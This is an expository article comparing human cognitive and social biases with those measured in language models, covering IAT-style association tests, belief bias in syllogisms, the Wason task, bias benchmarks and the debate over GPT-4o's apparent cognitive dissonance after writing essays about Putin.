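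They then gave eight models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, a test based on the IAT. The prompt lists words in random order and asks the model to write one of two words after each, such as "Julia" or "Ben". For a test of gender and science, the score is the share of humanities subjects labelled with the female word, plus the share of science subjects labelled with the male word, minus 1. In one reply, GPT-4 labelled five of seven humanities subjects "girl" and five of seven science subjects "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 1 means the model's answers all fit the stereotype, 0 means they lean neither way, and −1 means they all reverse it.

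On average, the models were biased for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one of the large runs, average scores ranged from 0.03 for the smallest Llama 2 chat model to 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus, with GPT-4 at 0.39. Larger models generally showed more bias.

In a second test, the model made decisions. In one prompt, it wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The decisions also tended to follow the stereotypes, but less strongly than the word associations did.

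When GPT-4 did both tests in the same prompt, a rise in the association score from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. Bai and colleagues describe the correlation as mainly a sanity check, because the decisions used the same groups and attributes as the word lists. GPT-4 also had its own word list in the prompt when it made the decision, so it might have been continuing a pattern, as Claude may have done with the slot machines.

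### Two systems, or one system with gaps in its training

Mahzarin Banaji, one of the psychologists who introduced the term "implicit bias", sees a close parallel between people and language models. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, she describes asking ChatGPT in early 2023 what its implicit biases were. It replied, "I am a white male." A month later, it answered that a machine has no biases except those it may have inherited from its training data. Banaji thinks ChatGPT still had the biases but had learned to cover them, much as a child learns what is polite to say. In her view, developers are building models with "a more implicit, less publicly accessible system" under an explicit one.

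Two replies are weak evidence, since a chat assistant can answer the same question differently on different days. The way developers train models gives the idea more support, because pretraining can store associations that later training discourages the model from expressing. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that training against explicit bias may leave implicit associations unchanged.

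But a model can behave this way without having two systems. Its later training may have taught it to avoid stereotypes in questions that look like the training examples, and this may not have carried over to other formats. A request to agree that women are bad managers is easier to recognise as involving a stereotype than a request to label a list of words. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, models refused 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word lists. GPT-4 was also less biased when it judged one person at a time than when it had to divide two roles between two people.

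The race tests give a more specific reason to doubt that there is a hidden attitude. In one large run, models scored 0.71 on average when choosing between the words "black" and "white", but −0.03 when choosing between typical African American and European American family names. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compares models before and after the training that discourages explicit bias. With training, the share of "black" choices for negative words rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would mean no bias. When the prompts included racial names, the trained models' share was only 38.5%.

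The paper's explanation is that the trained models treat "black" and "white" as colours when the prompt could mean either colour or race. If so, the training may have taught the models to avoid racial associations only when they treat the prompt as being about race. Alternatively, the high scores may reflect the usual connotations of dark and light rather than an association with people. Both possibilities fit the low scores for names, but neither explains the results for gender and careers, where the models chose between names such as Julia and Ben.

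Researchers can also look for two systems by testing whether reasoning first changes a model's answers. Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes with models that either answered immediately or first wrote out intermediate steps. If these steps work like deliberation in people, they should bring the answers closer to the models' explicit views.

| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
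|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is more informative than the GPT result because it comes from testing the same model with reasoning on and off, while GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Reasoning did not reduce bias for words such as "cause" and "restore", even though the models, like people, had rated the two sets as about equally neutral. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning gives more influence to the social values emphasised in training, rather than weakening associations in general. This fits the idea of a single system with gaps in its training. However, someone who had to label "happiness" as either "cause" or "restore" might well choose "restore" after careful thought, so the test may not separate quick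 associations from considered judgments.

Models also differ from people in that their implicit and explicit biases seem to go together. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested attitudes to Straattaal, a variety of Dutch associated with several ethnic groups. Models with more stereotyped word associations also gave more stereotyped explicit ratings. The correlation was 0.67 when the word test named the language varieties and ethnic backgrounds, and weaker but still significant when it did not. Naming the groups made the two tasks more alike, which may partly explain the stronger correlation.

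Banaji's later research shows how much a word-association score can depend on the prompt. With Steven Lehr and Mary Cipperman, she found that GPT, Gemini and Claude paired positive words with their own names and negative words with a competitor's. The preference disappeared when the researchers used a version without the text that tells a model which model it is, and returned when they added that text. When they told a model that it was a different one, its preference shifted to the false identity. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, argue that models can also form new social biases as they explore, so training text may not be the only source of bias.

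Bai and colleagues measured associations in the internal activity of a small Llama 3 chat model and compared them with its answers. Across the stereotypes, the correlation was 0.73 at layer 13 but only 0.30 at layer 32, the last layer, where it was not significant. This drop would be expected if later layers partly changed an association held in the middle layers, but in most of the analyses the relation did not hold for individual prompts. Removing the association from the middle layers, a form of ablation, could test this explanation. If the model's word choices stayed the same, then the internal association did not produce them.

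### The dispute over the human test

All these comparisons assume that the IAT measures something worth comparing, which psychologists have debated for decades. One complaint is that people who take the test twice often get different scores. The correlation between the two scores is roughly 0.5 in reviews of the research, which is too low to draw firm conclusions about an individual. This random variation mostly cancels out in the average of a large group. Caliskan's comparison used group results, so the complaint doesn't undermine it, but it would undermine a comparison between a language model and one person's score.

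The IAT also predicts behaviour weakly. In 2013, Frederick Oswald and colleagues combined studies of ethnic and racial discrimination and found correlations of about 0.15 between IAT scores and behaviour, which means the scores accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Defenders of the test reply that small effects can add up over many people and decisions. Small effects from a model that millions of people use could add up in the same way.

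Caliskan and colleagues apply their findings to hiring. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent employers nearly 5,000 otherwise identical résumés, and applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. GloVe linked those names with pleasant words, which Caliskan and colleagues count as evidence that implicit bias contributed to the employers' choices. The GloVe result shows that the association exists in text, but if the IAT hardly predicts what people do, the result is weak evidence about why employers discriminated. It is also weak evidence that the model would discriminate. Researchers have to test that directly, using decisions less closely matched to the word lists than those in Bai's study.

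The most basic disagreement is over whether the test measures people's own attitudes or their surroundings. Psychologists traditionally interpreted the scores as measures of unconscious personal attitudes. Apsel and Jones favour a newer view, in which people automatically learn what tends to go together in their environment, whatever they believe. Keith Payne and colleagues argued for a related view in 2017, pointing out that the average scores of regions are much more stable than the scores of individuals.

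If the IAT mainly measures people's surroundings, we should expect it to agree with word vectors, because both reflect the same culture. Caliskan and her coauthors say their results make the IAT more credible, and on this view they are right. We would then learn more about the culture than about the mind from the comparison, and a chat assistant's "implicit bias" could reflect its training text without any underlying attitude.

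If the IAT measures personal attitudes, the agreement is harder to interpret, because GloVe's vectors combine the writing of many people and cannot correspond to any one person's attitude. For Banaji's parallel to hold, the same association would also have to affect a language model's decisions in tasks that do not resemble the word test, because an attitude should influence many kinds of behaviour.

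## Errors of reasoning and decision in people and language models

A social association doesn't necessarily break a rule of reasoning, but many of the errors psychologists have found in people do. One of the most consistently observed is belief bias, the tendency to accept an invalid argument more readily when its conclusion is believable. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Whether the conclusion is actually true doesn't matter.

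Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, illustrate the bias with two arguments of the form "all A are B, some B are C, therefore some A are C". In one, all students read and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. In the other, all students read and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors.

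One counterexample shows that this form is invalid. A village could have two inhabitants, Ann and Bob, who both read. Ann is a student who has never written an essay, and Bob writes essays but is not a student. All the students in the village read, and someone who reads writes essays, but no student does. If Bob is a professor, the same example shows that the argument about professors is invalid too. Yet people often call the argument about essays valid and are much less likely to accept the one about professors. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker.

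### Three reasoning tasks for people and models

Belief bias is an example of a content effect, in which a problem's subject matter affects how well people reason about it. Lampinen and colleagues looked for content effects in people and in language models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5 and several of Google's PaLM 2 models. They wrote new problems, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

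In the easiest task, people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". The logical completion is that seas are smaller than puddles, but the opposite is more believable. Both groups did well, and believability had no detectable effect on their accuracy. Both were less accurate on syllogisms like the ones about students, and did better when the believable answer was also the logical one. As in the 1983 experiment, the main error was to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed.

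Even among problems of the same type, those that people found harder also tended to be harder for the models. The models were also less confident about the problems that people took longer to answer. Confidence here means the gap between the log-probabilities of a model's two most probable answers. Agreement on individual problems is better evidence than similar averages, because two unrelated processes are less likely to produce it by chance. But some problems may have been awkwardly worded, which could make them harder for almost any reader.

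The remaining task was the Wason selection task. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To find out whether the rule is true, you have to turn over D and 7, because only a D paired with another number would break it. Most people choose D, but many choose 3 instead of 7. Turning over the 3 is useless, since the rule allows any letter behind it. Many more people get the answer right when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

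Participants had to choose exactly two cards, so random guessing would be right one time in six. Overall, people did not do reliably better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models also did better on realistic rules, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance in two of them. The models were generally more accurate than people.

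People and models also made different errors. People tended to choose the two cards mentioned in the rule. Models did this less often and were more likely to choose a card the rule did not apply to, such as F. This is only weak evidence against a shared process, because the models' errors depended partly on how the researchers scored the answers. People could also click on one card at a time and change their minds, whereas the models had to give both cards at once.

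### Belief bias in newer models

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 160 arguments to 14 more recent models. They measured belief bias as a model's accuracy on arguments where logic and believability agree minus its accuracy on arguments where the two conflict. Twelve models had a positive bias score, and the average was 10.8 percentage points. The best reasoners had bias scores below 2, while weaker models had scores as high as 46.9.

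The high bias scores may not be due to belief. Half of the arguments used made-up words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted the conclusions of these arguments as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that always answered "invalid" would therefore be right on 78% of the first group and 26% of the second, giving it a belief bias of 52 points even though it ignored the content of every argument. The low scores are easier to interpret, because a model that gets nearly every argument right can't be making many errors due to belief.

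Some of the improvement may come from writing out intermediate steps before answering. *DERELAB* (2026) tests for confirmation bias in how models update beliefs that conflict with new evidence, and reports a significant bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. The bias almost disappeared in Qwen3-32B with extended thinking when the model reasoned about rules that hold by default. But in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models told to reason step by step and ignore plausibility still often wrote logical-looking steps towards the believable answer. Extended thinking may work better than such a prompt because developers have trained models to use it.

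There is also some evidence about the mechanism from Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025), who studied the parts of language models that carry out syllogistic reasoning. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), they found that other attention heads, which carry beliefs about the world, can interfere with this reasoning. That paper is an entry in a competition that used 960 syllogisms and deducted points from systems whose accuracy depended on believability. Engineers thus treat belief bias as a fault to remove, so its absence from a newer model may show only that they succeeded.

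### How the results vary with the model and the prompt

In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski found that another kind of human-like error became more common as OpenAI's models grew larger, then largely disappeared in ChatGPT. They tested the models on questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, so the correct answer is 5 cents. Someone who tested only the last model before ChatGPT might have concluded that larger models reason more like people.

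The largest comparison here is *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), which tested 45 models for eight biases. The researchers collected more than 2.8 million responses to 220 decision scenarios that they developed with psychologists. They varied the names and numbers in each scenario, wrote five versions of the prompt with increasing detail, and counted how often a model gave the answer that fitted the bias. Averaged across the eight biases, this rate ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

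This table compares the least detailed prompt with one that listed the steps to take and described what a good answer should be like:

| Bias | Typical biased response | Least detailed prompt | More detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Staying close to an irrelevant number | 38.9% | 37.9% |
| Availability | Overrating a risk after hearing a vivid story | 27.8% | 12.9% |
| Confirmation | Favouring what one already believes | 13.0% | 12.1% |
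| Framing | Choosing the option with the more positive wording | 52.7% | 46.2% |
| Overattribution | Blaming character instead of circumstances | 33.3% | 45.3% |
| Prospect theory | Giving up a better average return to avoid a loss | 45.8% | 37.5% |
| Representativeness | Guessing someone's job from their clothes | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| Interpretation | Reading an ambiguous event as good or bad | 44.5% | 34.9% |

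Adding detail to the prompt reduced most of the biases but made overattribution worse. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the extra detail drew attention to the parts of the prompt that encouraged that bias. A test with only one wording could therefore make a model look much more or less biased than it usually does.

Some of these answers may not be errors. One example of representativeness bias involves an electrician and a therapist, one wearing overalls and the other smart clothes. The researchers count it as biased to guess that the smartly dressed person is the therapist, but if electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, the clothes are evidence. Part of the rate for representativeness, the highest in the table, may therefore reflect reasonable guesses.

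The name of a bias can be misleading because the same name can cover different tests. Confirmation bias was the rarest of the eight biases Knipper and colleagues tested, but it was nearly universal in *DERELAB*. The first test involved everyday decisions, such as which medicine to ask for, and the second involved revising conclusions from rules. A human error and a model's error may likewise have different causes even if they share a name.

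Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBias* that warning models about biases made them much less likely to choose whichever option came first in a list, but slightly worsened biases of judgement such as anchoring. In two of the models, a probe of internal activity distinguished prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut from prompts that discouraged one, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. However, the two kinds of prompt contained different words, so the probe may have detected the wording. As a stronger test, the researchers changed the internal activity along the direction that separated the two kinds of prompt. This reduced the rate of biased answers by 26% to 32%, although it also harmed one model's other abilities when the researchers targeted judgement biases.

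The directions in the two models were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01. This doesn't show that the models represent biases differently, because the numbering of units in a network is arbitrary. Two models could hold the same information in the same arrangement and still have directions that look unrelated. To compare the directions, the researchers would first have to map one model's activity onto the other's, as in the comparisons between animals described earlier.

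### An error that people make more often

Language models can also be less likely than people to accept false beliefs that are common in the text they learn from. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 popular myths about psychology were true, including the myth that we use only 10% of our brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. In earlier research, the figures for people were 63% and 51%.

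All 50 claims were supposed to be false, so a model that tended to answer "false" would score well even if it had learned nothing about psychology. The myths also come from a popular book that debunks them. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the models may have been trained on more text refuting the myths than supporting them, but the developers have not released the training data needed to check.

The models' answers were also easy to change. They generally accepted more myths when the prompt began "I truly believe". When the researchers added an argument for each myth, written by a language model, Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths and Gemini accepted 51%, but the Llama 4 model accepted only 4%. Whether people are more gullible than models therefore depends on the model and on what else is in the prompt.

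### Where the biases come from in training

Researchers can train copies of a language model on different data, which they cannot do with a person. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), an early study, compared models before and after instruction tuning on belief bias, the decoy effect and the certainty effect. In the decoy effect, adding a clearly inferior product makes people more likely to choose the product it most resembles.

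Showing the certainty effect requires two choices. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The second choice is the same as the first with both probabilities multiplied by four, so a consistent decision maker who cared only about the value and probability of each prize would not switch.

The researchers scored each bias by how much more often a model chose the relevant answer when the problem contained something that could trigger the bias. A model that did so 90% of the time with the trigger and 70% without it would score 0.20. After instruction tuning, the certainty effect score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 in a Mistral model, and the belief bias score for valid arguments rose from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5, a model from Google. The decoy effect increased in some versions of the test but not in others.

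A low bias score before instruction tuning may not mean that tuning causes these biases, because a model that can't do a task and answers at random has a bias of zero. The researchers also had to score the two kinds of model differently. They read the answers that tuned models wrote, but compared the probabilities that pretrained models assigned to a fixed set of answers, because pretrained models often failed to give an answer.

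Three of the same researchers later tested the cause more directly in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). They started with two pretrained models, T5 and OLMo. Instruction tuning had pushed some of the models' biases in opposite directions. For valid arguments, for example, the belief bias score had risen to 0.50 in T5 but dropped to −0.32 in OLMo. The researchers tuned each pretrained model on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. If the instruction data caused the biases, swapping the data should have swapped the biases too.

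They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which set such things as the order of the training examples. This gave 12 models, and the researchers tested each for 32 biases. Some scores were close to zero with one seed and much higher with another, so a single training run is a poor guide to a model's biases. To compare overall patterns, they treated a model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the distances between points:

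| How the researchers grouped the models | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 |

Models built on different pretrained models were about 12% further apart than models built on the same one. Models tuned on different instruction data were only about 4% further apart than models tuned on the same data. The silhouette score, which measures how cleanly points fall into groups and has a maximum of 1, was 0.104 for pretraining and 0.028 for instruction data. Only the pretraining score was statistically significant. After the exchange of instruction data, most of the models based on OLMo kept their negative scores for the certainty effect and for valid arguments, and most of those based on T5 kept their positive ones. The researchers found the same overall pattern in versions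 of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people tuned.

Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low, so the groups overlapped considerably. The measured effect of pretraining also includes the effects of any other differences between the two starting models. T5 and OLMo differ in architecture and size, and either might explain part of the result.

The two studies are compatible. Pretraining may determine which biases a model is disposed to have, while instruction tuning makes the model answer questions well enough for those biases to appear. But neither study shows what in pretraining causes the biases. To find out, researchers would have to change the pretraining text, which Itzhak and his coauthors considered too expensive for models of this size.

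### Copying behaviour described in the prompt

One possible source of bias is text that describes how people behave. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how such descriptions affect GPT-4o and Qwen2.5. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that the currencies had equal value but that people treated them differently. In the first study, they told the models that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which shows a real preference for Tenits because people gave up money to get them. The models then chose between a guaranteed amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. They were more likely to take the guaranteed amount when it was in the currency people preferred. The effect was weaker but persisted when the guaranteed amount was only half of what the lottery paid.

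The second study reversed the amounts, so people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone would choose 12 units over 11 of equal value, so this choice reveals no preference between the currencies. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. In its written replies, GPT-4o interpreted the choice as a preference for Tenits in every run.

The remaining studies were about loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models could accept or reject coin tosses that would win $6 or lose some other amount. Suppose a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but rejects a loss of $5. A loss between these amounts would balance a $6 gain, so losses count between 6/5 and 6/4 times as much as gains. The researchers used the midpoint, 1.35, where a value of 1 would mean no loss aversion.

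In the third study, the prompt described an experiment in which people had been either loss averse or unusually willing to gamble. Qwen's average was about 1.74 when the prompt described people as loss averse and 0.93 to 0.94 when it described them as willing to gamble. It made no significant difference whether the prompt gave the number of participants as 43 or 10,583, although the smaller experiment would be less reliable.

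The fourth study used abstracts from real reviews of research on loss aversion. GPT-4o's average was 1.79 after it read an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, 1.04 after one that reported almost none, and 1.09 without any abstract. Qwen's averages changed in the same direction but by much less. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about human biases could therefore create the same biases in language models. If so, a model might acquire a bias that psychologists had overestimated in people. Psychologists disagree about whether people are loss averse on average, and Yechiam coauthored the review that found almost no loss aversion.

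However, the researchers put all the descriptions in the prompt and never changed the models' weights. So the studies show that models can copy behaviour they have just read about, but not that their usual biases came from such descriptions in pretraining. In the fourth study, the prompt also told the models to use only the information provided, so the models followed the abstract partly because they were told to.

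The second study is the most surprising, but it lacked a human comparison, so we can't say whether the mistake is peculiar to language models. People usually assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something. If someone told you that people treat two currencies differently and then gave four examples in which people chose Tenits, you might also conclude that people like Tenits, though that would still be a logical mistake.

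### Which human explanations could apply to models

Some psychologists explain biases by limits on memory and time. The memory explanation does not easily apply to language models solving short syllogisms, because a model can use every word of the problem when it answers. The time explanation is more promising. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that must answer in one word cannot spend longer on a harder problem. Writing out steps gives it more computation and somewhere to keep intermediate results. Lampinen and colleagues found that this helped strong models with arbitrary versions of the Wason task, much as people who took longer were more accurate. But people who take longer may be more careful, and writing out steps did not reliably remove belief bias from models.

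A related explanation is that biases are useful shortcuts. Suppose someone hears 100 arguments in everyday life. Of the 80 with believable conclusions, 70 are valid, and of the 20 with unbelievable conclusions, 5 are valid. If she accepts every argument with a believable conclusion and rejects the rest, she will be right about 85 of them. In an experiment where half of each kind are valid, the same habit is no better than guessing. A language model could learn this shortcut from text if believable conclusions and valid arguments tend to go together there too. This explanation applies to models better than the others do, because it requires only that people and models learn from material with similar patterns, not that they have similar limits or reason by the same steps.

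Experience of the world might also explain why people reason better about familiar situations. Language models have no experience of checking ages in a bar, but reading about people who do this seems to be enough to help them with realistic rules. Some psychologists attribute the human advantage with such rules to an evolved ability to reason about social obligations. The models' results suggest that a learner can show the advantage without having evolved this ability, though people may still have it.

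Language models learn from text that contains people's reasoning errors, so a model might copy an error without having any of the reasons that led people to make it. This complication did not arise with the networks trained to recognise faces, because the photographs they learned from do not contain people's mistakes in recognising faces. Lampinen and colleagues consider both copying and useful shortcuts possible explanations, and propose changing the training data to find out which features produce the biases. One such experiment would remove invalid arguments from a small model's pretraining text while leaving the text's facts about the world intact. If belief bias remained, copying would be a less likely explanation.

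### Do errors show that models cannot reason?

Critics often cite a language model's mistakes as evidence that it does not reason. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply that people make systematic errors too. Psychologists conclude from the mistake about the bank clerk, described earlier, that people use a shortcut in some situations, not that they cannot reason about probability. Many people also answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know it was Noah's Ark.

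Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a riddle about a surgeon who refuses to operate on a boy because "that boy is my son", although the boy's father has just died. The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models have given the same answer even in a version where the mother has died. In both cases, familiar wording may trigger a learned answer before the person or model checks the details.

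Human error rates weaken the evidence that a failure gives against a model's ability to reason, but they don't remove it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we think there is a 50% chance that a model can reason, and that a system that can't reason would fail a question 80% of the time. If a system that can reason would fail it 5% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model can reason to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.80), or about 6%. If systems that can reason fail 40% of the time because the question contains a trap, the probability drops only to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.80), or 33%. Human errors weaken the evidence most for belief bias and the Moses question, where people who can reason often make the same mistake. They weaken it less for the altered riddle, because most people would probably notice that a dead mother cannot be the surgeon.

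## Attitude change after writing an essay

People sometimes change an opinion to fit something they have just done, even if doing it taught them nothing new about the subject. The psychologist Leon Festinger explained this in 1957 with his theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that two inconsistent thoughts cause discomfort and that people reduce it by changing one of them. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* gives his example of a smoker who learns that smoking is dangerous. The smoker could quit, but is more likely to question the evidence or think of a 90-year-old grandmother who smokes all day.

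In 2025, researchers reported a similar change in a language model and concluded that it had developed something like a sense of self. Critics disputed this conclusion, and the human effect used for comparison had already come into doubt in 2024.

### The induced-compliance experiment

A common way to test the theory is to get people to argue for a view they reject, which psychologists call induced compliance. A researcher might ask students who oppose higher tuition fees to write arguments supporting higher fees, and then ask what they think of higher fees. Students who had to write the arguments can tell themselves that they were only following instructions. Students who think they agreed freely don't have that excuse, so they should feel more discomfort and end up more favourable to higher fees. To make students think they agreed freely, researchers usually say that the decision is up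 to them but that arguments on one side would be more helpful.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, explain that the first experiments varied how much people were paid instead of how much choice they had. A large payment, unlike a small one, justifies arguing for something you reject.

Two other theories predict attitude change without discomfort. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people work out their attitudes partly from their behaviour, as an observer would. A student might reason that she agreed to argue for higher fees, so she can't be strongly against them. In self-persuasion, the student's own arguments convince her, which could happen whether or not she had a choice.

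### GPT-4o's ratings of Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) gave the test to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Mahzarin Banaji, the psychologist who sees a parallel between implicit bias in people and in language models, is a coauthor. In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 positive essays about the Russian leader Vladimir Putin, 50 negative ones, and 50 on an unrelated subject, the normal distribution in statistics. The prompt for the Putin essays said that GPT-4o could freely choose whether to write a positive or a negative essay, but that one kind would be more useful to the researchers.

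The researchers then told GPT-4o that they were moving on to an unrelated task. They asked for its "true perceptions" of Putin, based on its broad knowledge and not on the essay. It rated his overall leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic effectiveness and his vision on seven-point scales. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one answer could not affect the next. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin varied between days and user accounts, so the researchers tested the three kinds of essay on the same account and day.

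The ratings moved in the direction of the essay. The researchers measured the size of the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Cohen's d was 2.2 for the positive essay and 1.8 for the negative one, each compared with the control essay.

The second study had 900 runs, 150 for each of six conditions. In half of them, the prompt offered a choice as before, and in the other half it gave an order. The ratings in this table are standardised, so 1 means one standard deviation above the overall average:

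| Essay | Average rating, no choice | Average rating, choice | d against control, no choice | d against control, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Normal distribution (control) | −0.10 | 0.01 | | |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

For the positive essay without a choice, for example, the difference from control is 0.95 and the standard deviation is about 0.47, so d is about 2.0. Choice increased the shift from control by about a third for both kinds of essay, and both increases were statistically significant. The shift without a choice was therefore about three-quarters as large as the shift with one.

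One possible explanation for the effect of choice is that GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when the prompt offered a choice. To check, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the 600 essays about Putin on four measures of quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings hardly changed the effect, so a difference in quality probably doesn't explain it, although Claude's ratings could have missed subtler differences.

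Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of the human sense of self, because having a choice should affect a system only if it in some way treats the choice as its own. They do not claim that GPT-4o is conscious or feels discomfort, and they consider mimicry of human characteristics the most likely explanation. They changed "cognitive consistency" in the title to "cognitive dissonance" when they published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, but the abstract still left open how closely the model's behaviour reflects the human mechanism. According to Harvard, they found the same result with essays about President Xi Jinping of China and President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt.

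The researchers call the effects enormous by human standards, but d exaggerates the difference between GPT-4o and people because GPT-4o's ratings varied less. When GPT-4o was given a choice, d between the positive and negative essays was 4.2, yet Harvard reports a difference of 1.5 points for Putin's leadership and 2 points for his impact on Russia. These figures imply that ratings after the same kind of essay varied by only about half a point. In the large study of students by Vaidis and colleagues, attitudes varied by almost two points on a nine-point scale. A one-point shift would therefore give a d of about 2 for GPT-4o and about 0.5 for the students.

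### How earlier text affects later answers

A language model's context window is the text it can use when it produces the next token. In this experiment, the window contained the researchers' instructions and the essay. Lehr and colleagues use the term "context window effect" for the tendency of favourable text to make later text more favourable. This effect would not be surprising in a model trained on human writing, because an article that praises a leader at length rarely ends by condemning him. The essay remains in the context even if the model is asked to ignore it.

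Lehr and colleagues accept that the essay's tone carrying over could explain the shift in the first study, and the shift in the second study when the model had no choice. They argue that it cannot explain the effect of choice, because the tone carries over whether or not the model is given one. But the sentence offering the choice is also in the context window, and a model may have learned what usually follows such sentences.

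Suppose that half of all writers like a leader. If they can choose, 80% of those who like him write a positive essay, and so do 20% of those who don't. Then 80% of the positive essays come from writers who like him. If everyone has to write a positive essay, that share falls to 50%. A reader who knows that the writer had a choice should therefore expect the writer to rate the leader more favourably. A language model could make the same prediction about the author of the text it is continuing. The prediction resembles the inference in Bem's theory and requires neither discomfort nor a drive for consistency. The same reasoning applies to negative essays, so it fits the finding that choice strengthened the shift in both directions.

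That finding is harder to explain by dissonance, which arises only if the essay conflicts with the writer's view. If GPT-4o already rated Putin a bad leader, the negative essay did not conflict with its view. If its starting view was neutral, both essays conflicted with it to some extent.

### The critique and the reply

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study three times but varied whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user's message supplied it. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position in both cases. This happened on ChatGPT's website, through the API, and when the researchers put the whole exchange into a single text that labelled each part as the user's or the model's. They conclude that GPT-4o is sensitive to context in general and that the shift does not involve a conflict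 between its behaviour and its attitude.

They also object to treating the context window as a rival explanation to selfhood. Everything a language model writes depends on its context, they argue, so citing the context doesn't explain why a particular wording had a particular effect. Apparently irrelevant changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. In a questionnaire on moral values, GPT-3.5 identified as conservative in more than 99% of runs, but as liberal in more than 99% when researchers reversed the order of the options. On this view, the effect of offering a choice may be another example of sensitivity to wording.

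The new experiments are good evidence that GPT-4o did not have to write the essay for its ratings to shift. They provide no evidence about whether choice matters, because Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the second study. Even if people find someone else's essay persuasive, writing one themselves can have a further effect.

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff object more generally to dismissing language models as "just" next-token predictors without saying which capacity the models lack. Everything people do depends on their neurons, but some of it still has a psychological explanation. Similarly, a model's dependence on its context window does not rule out an analogue of selfhood. Evidence for such an analogue would have to be a pattern of results that simpler explanations do not predict.

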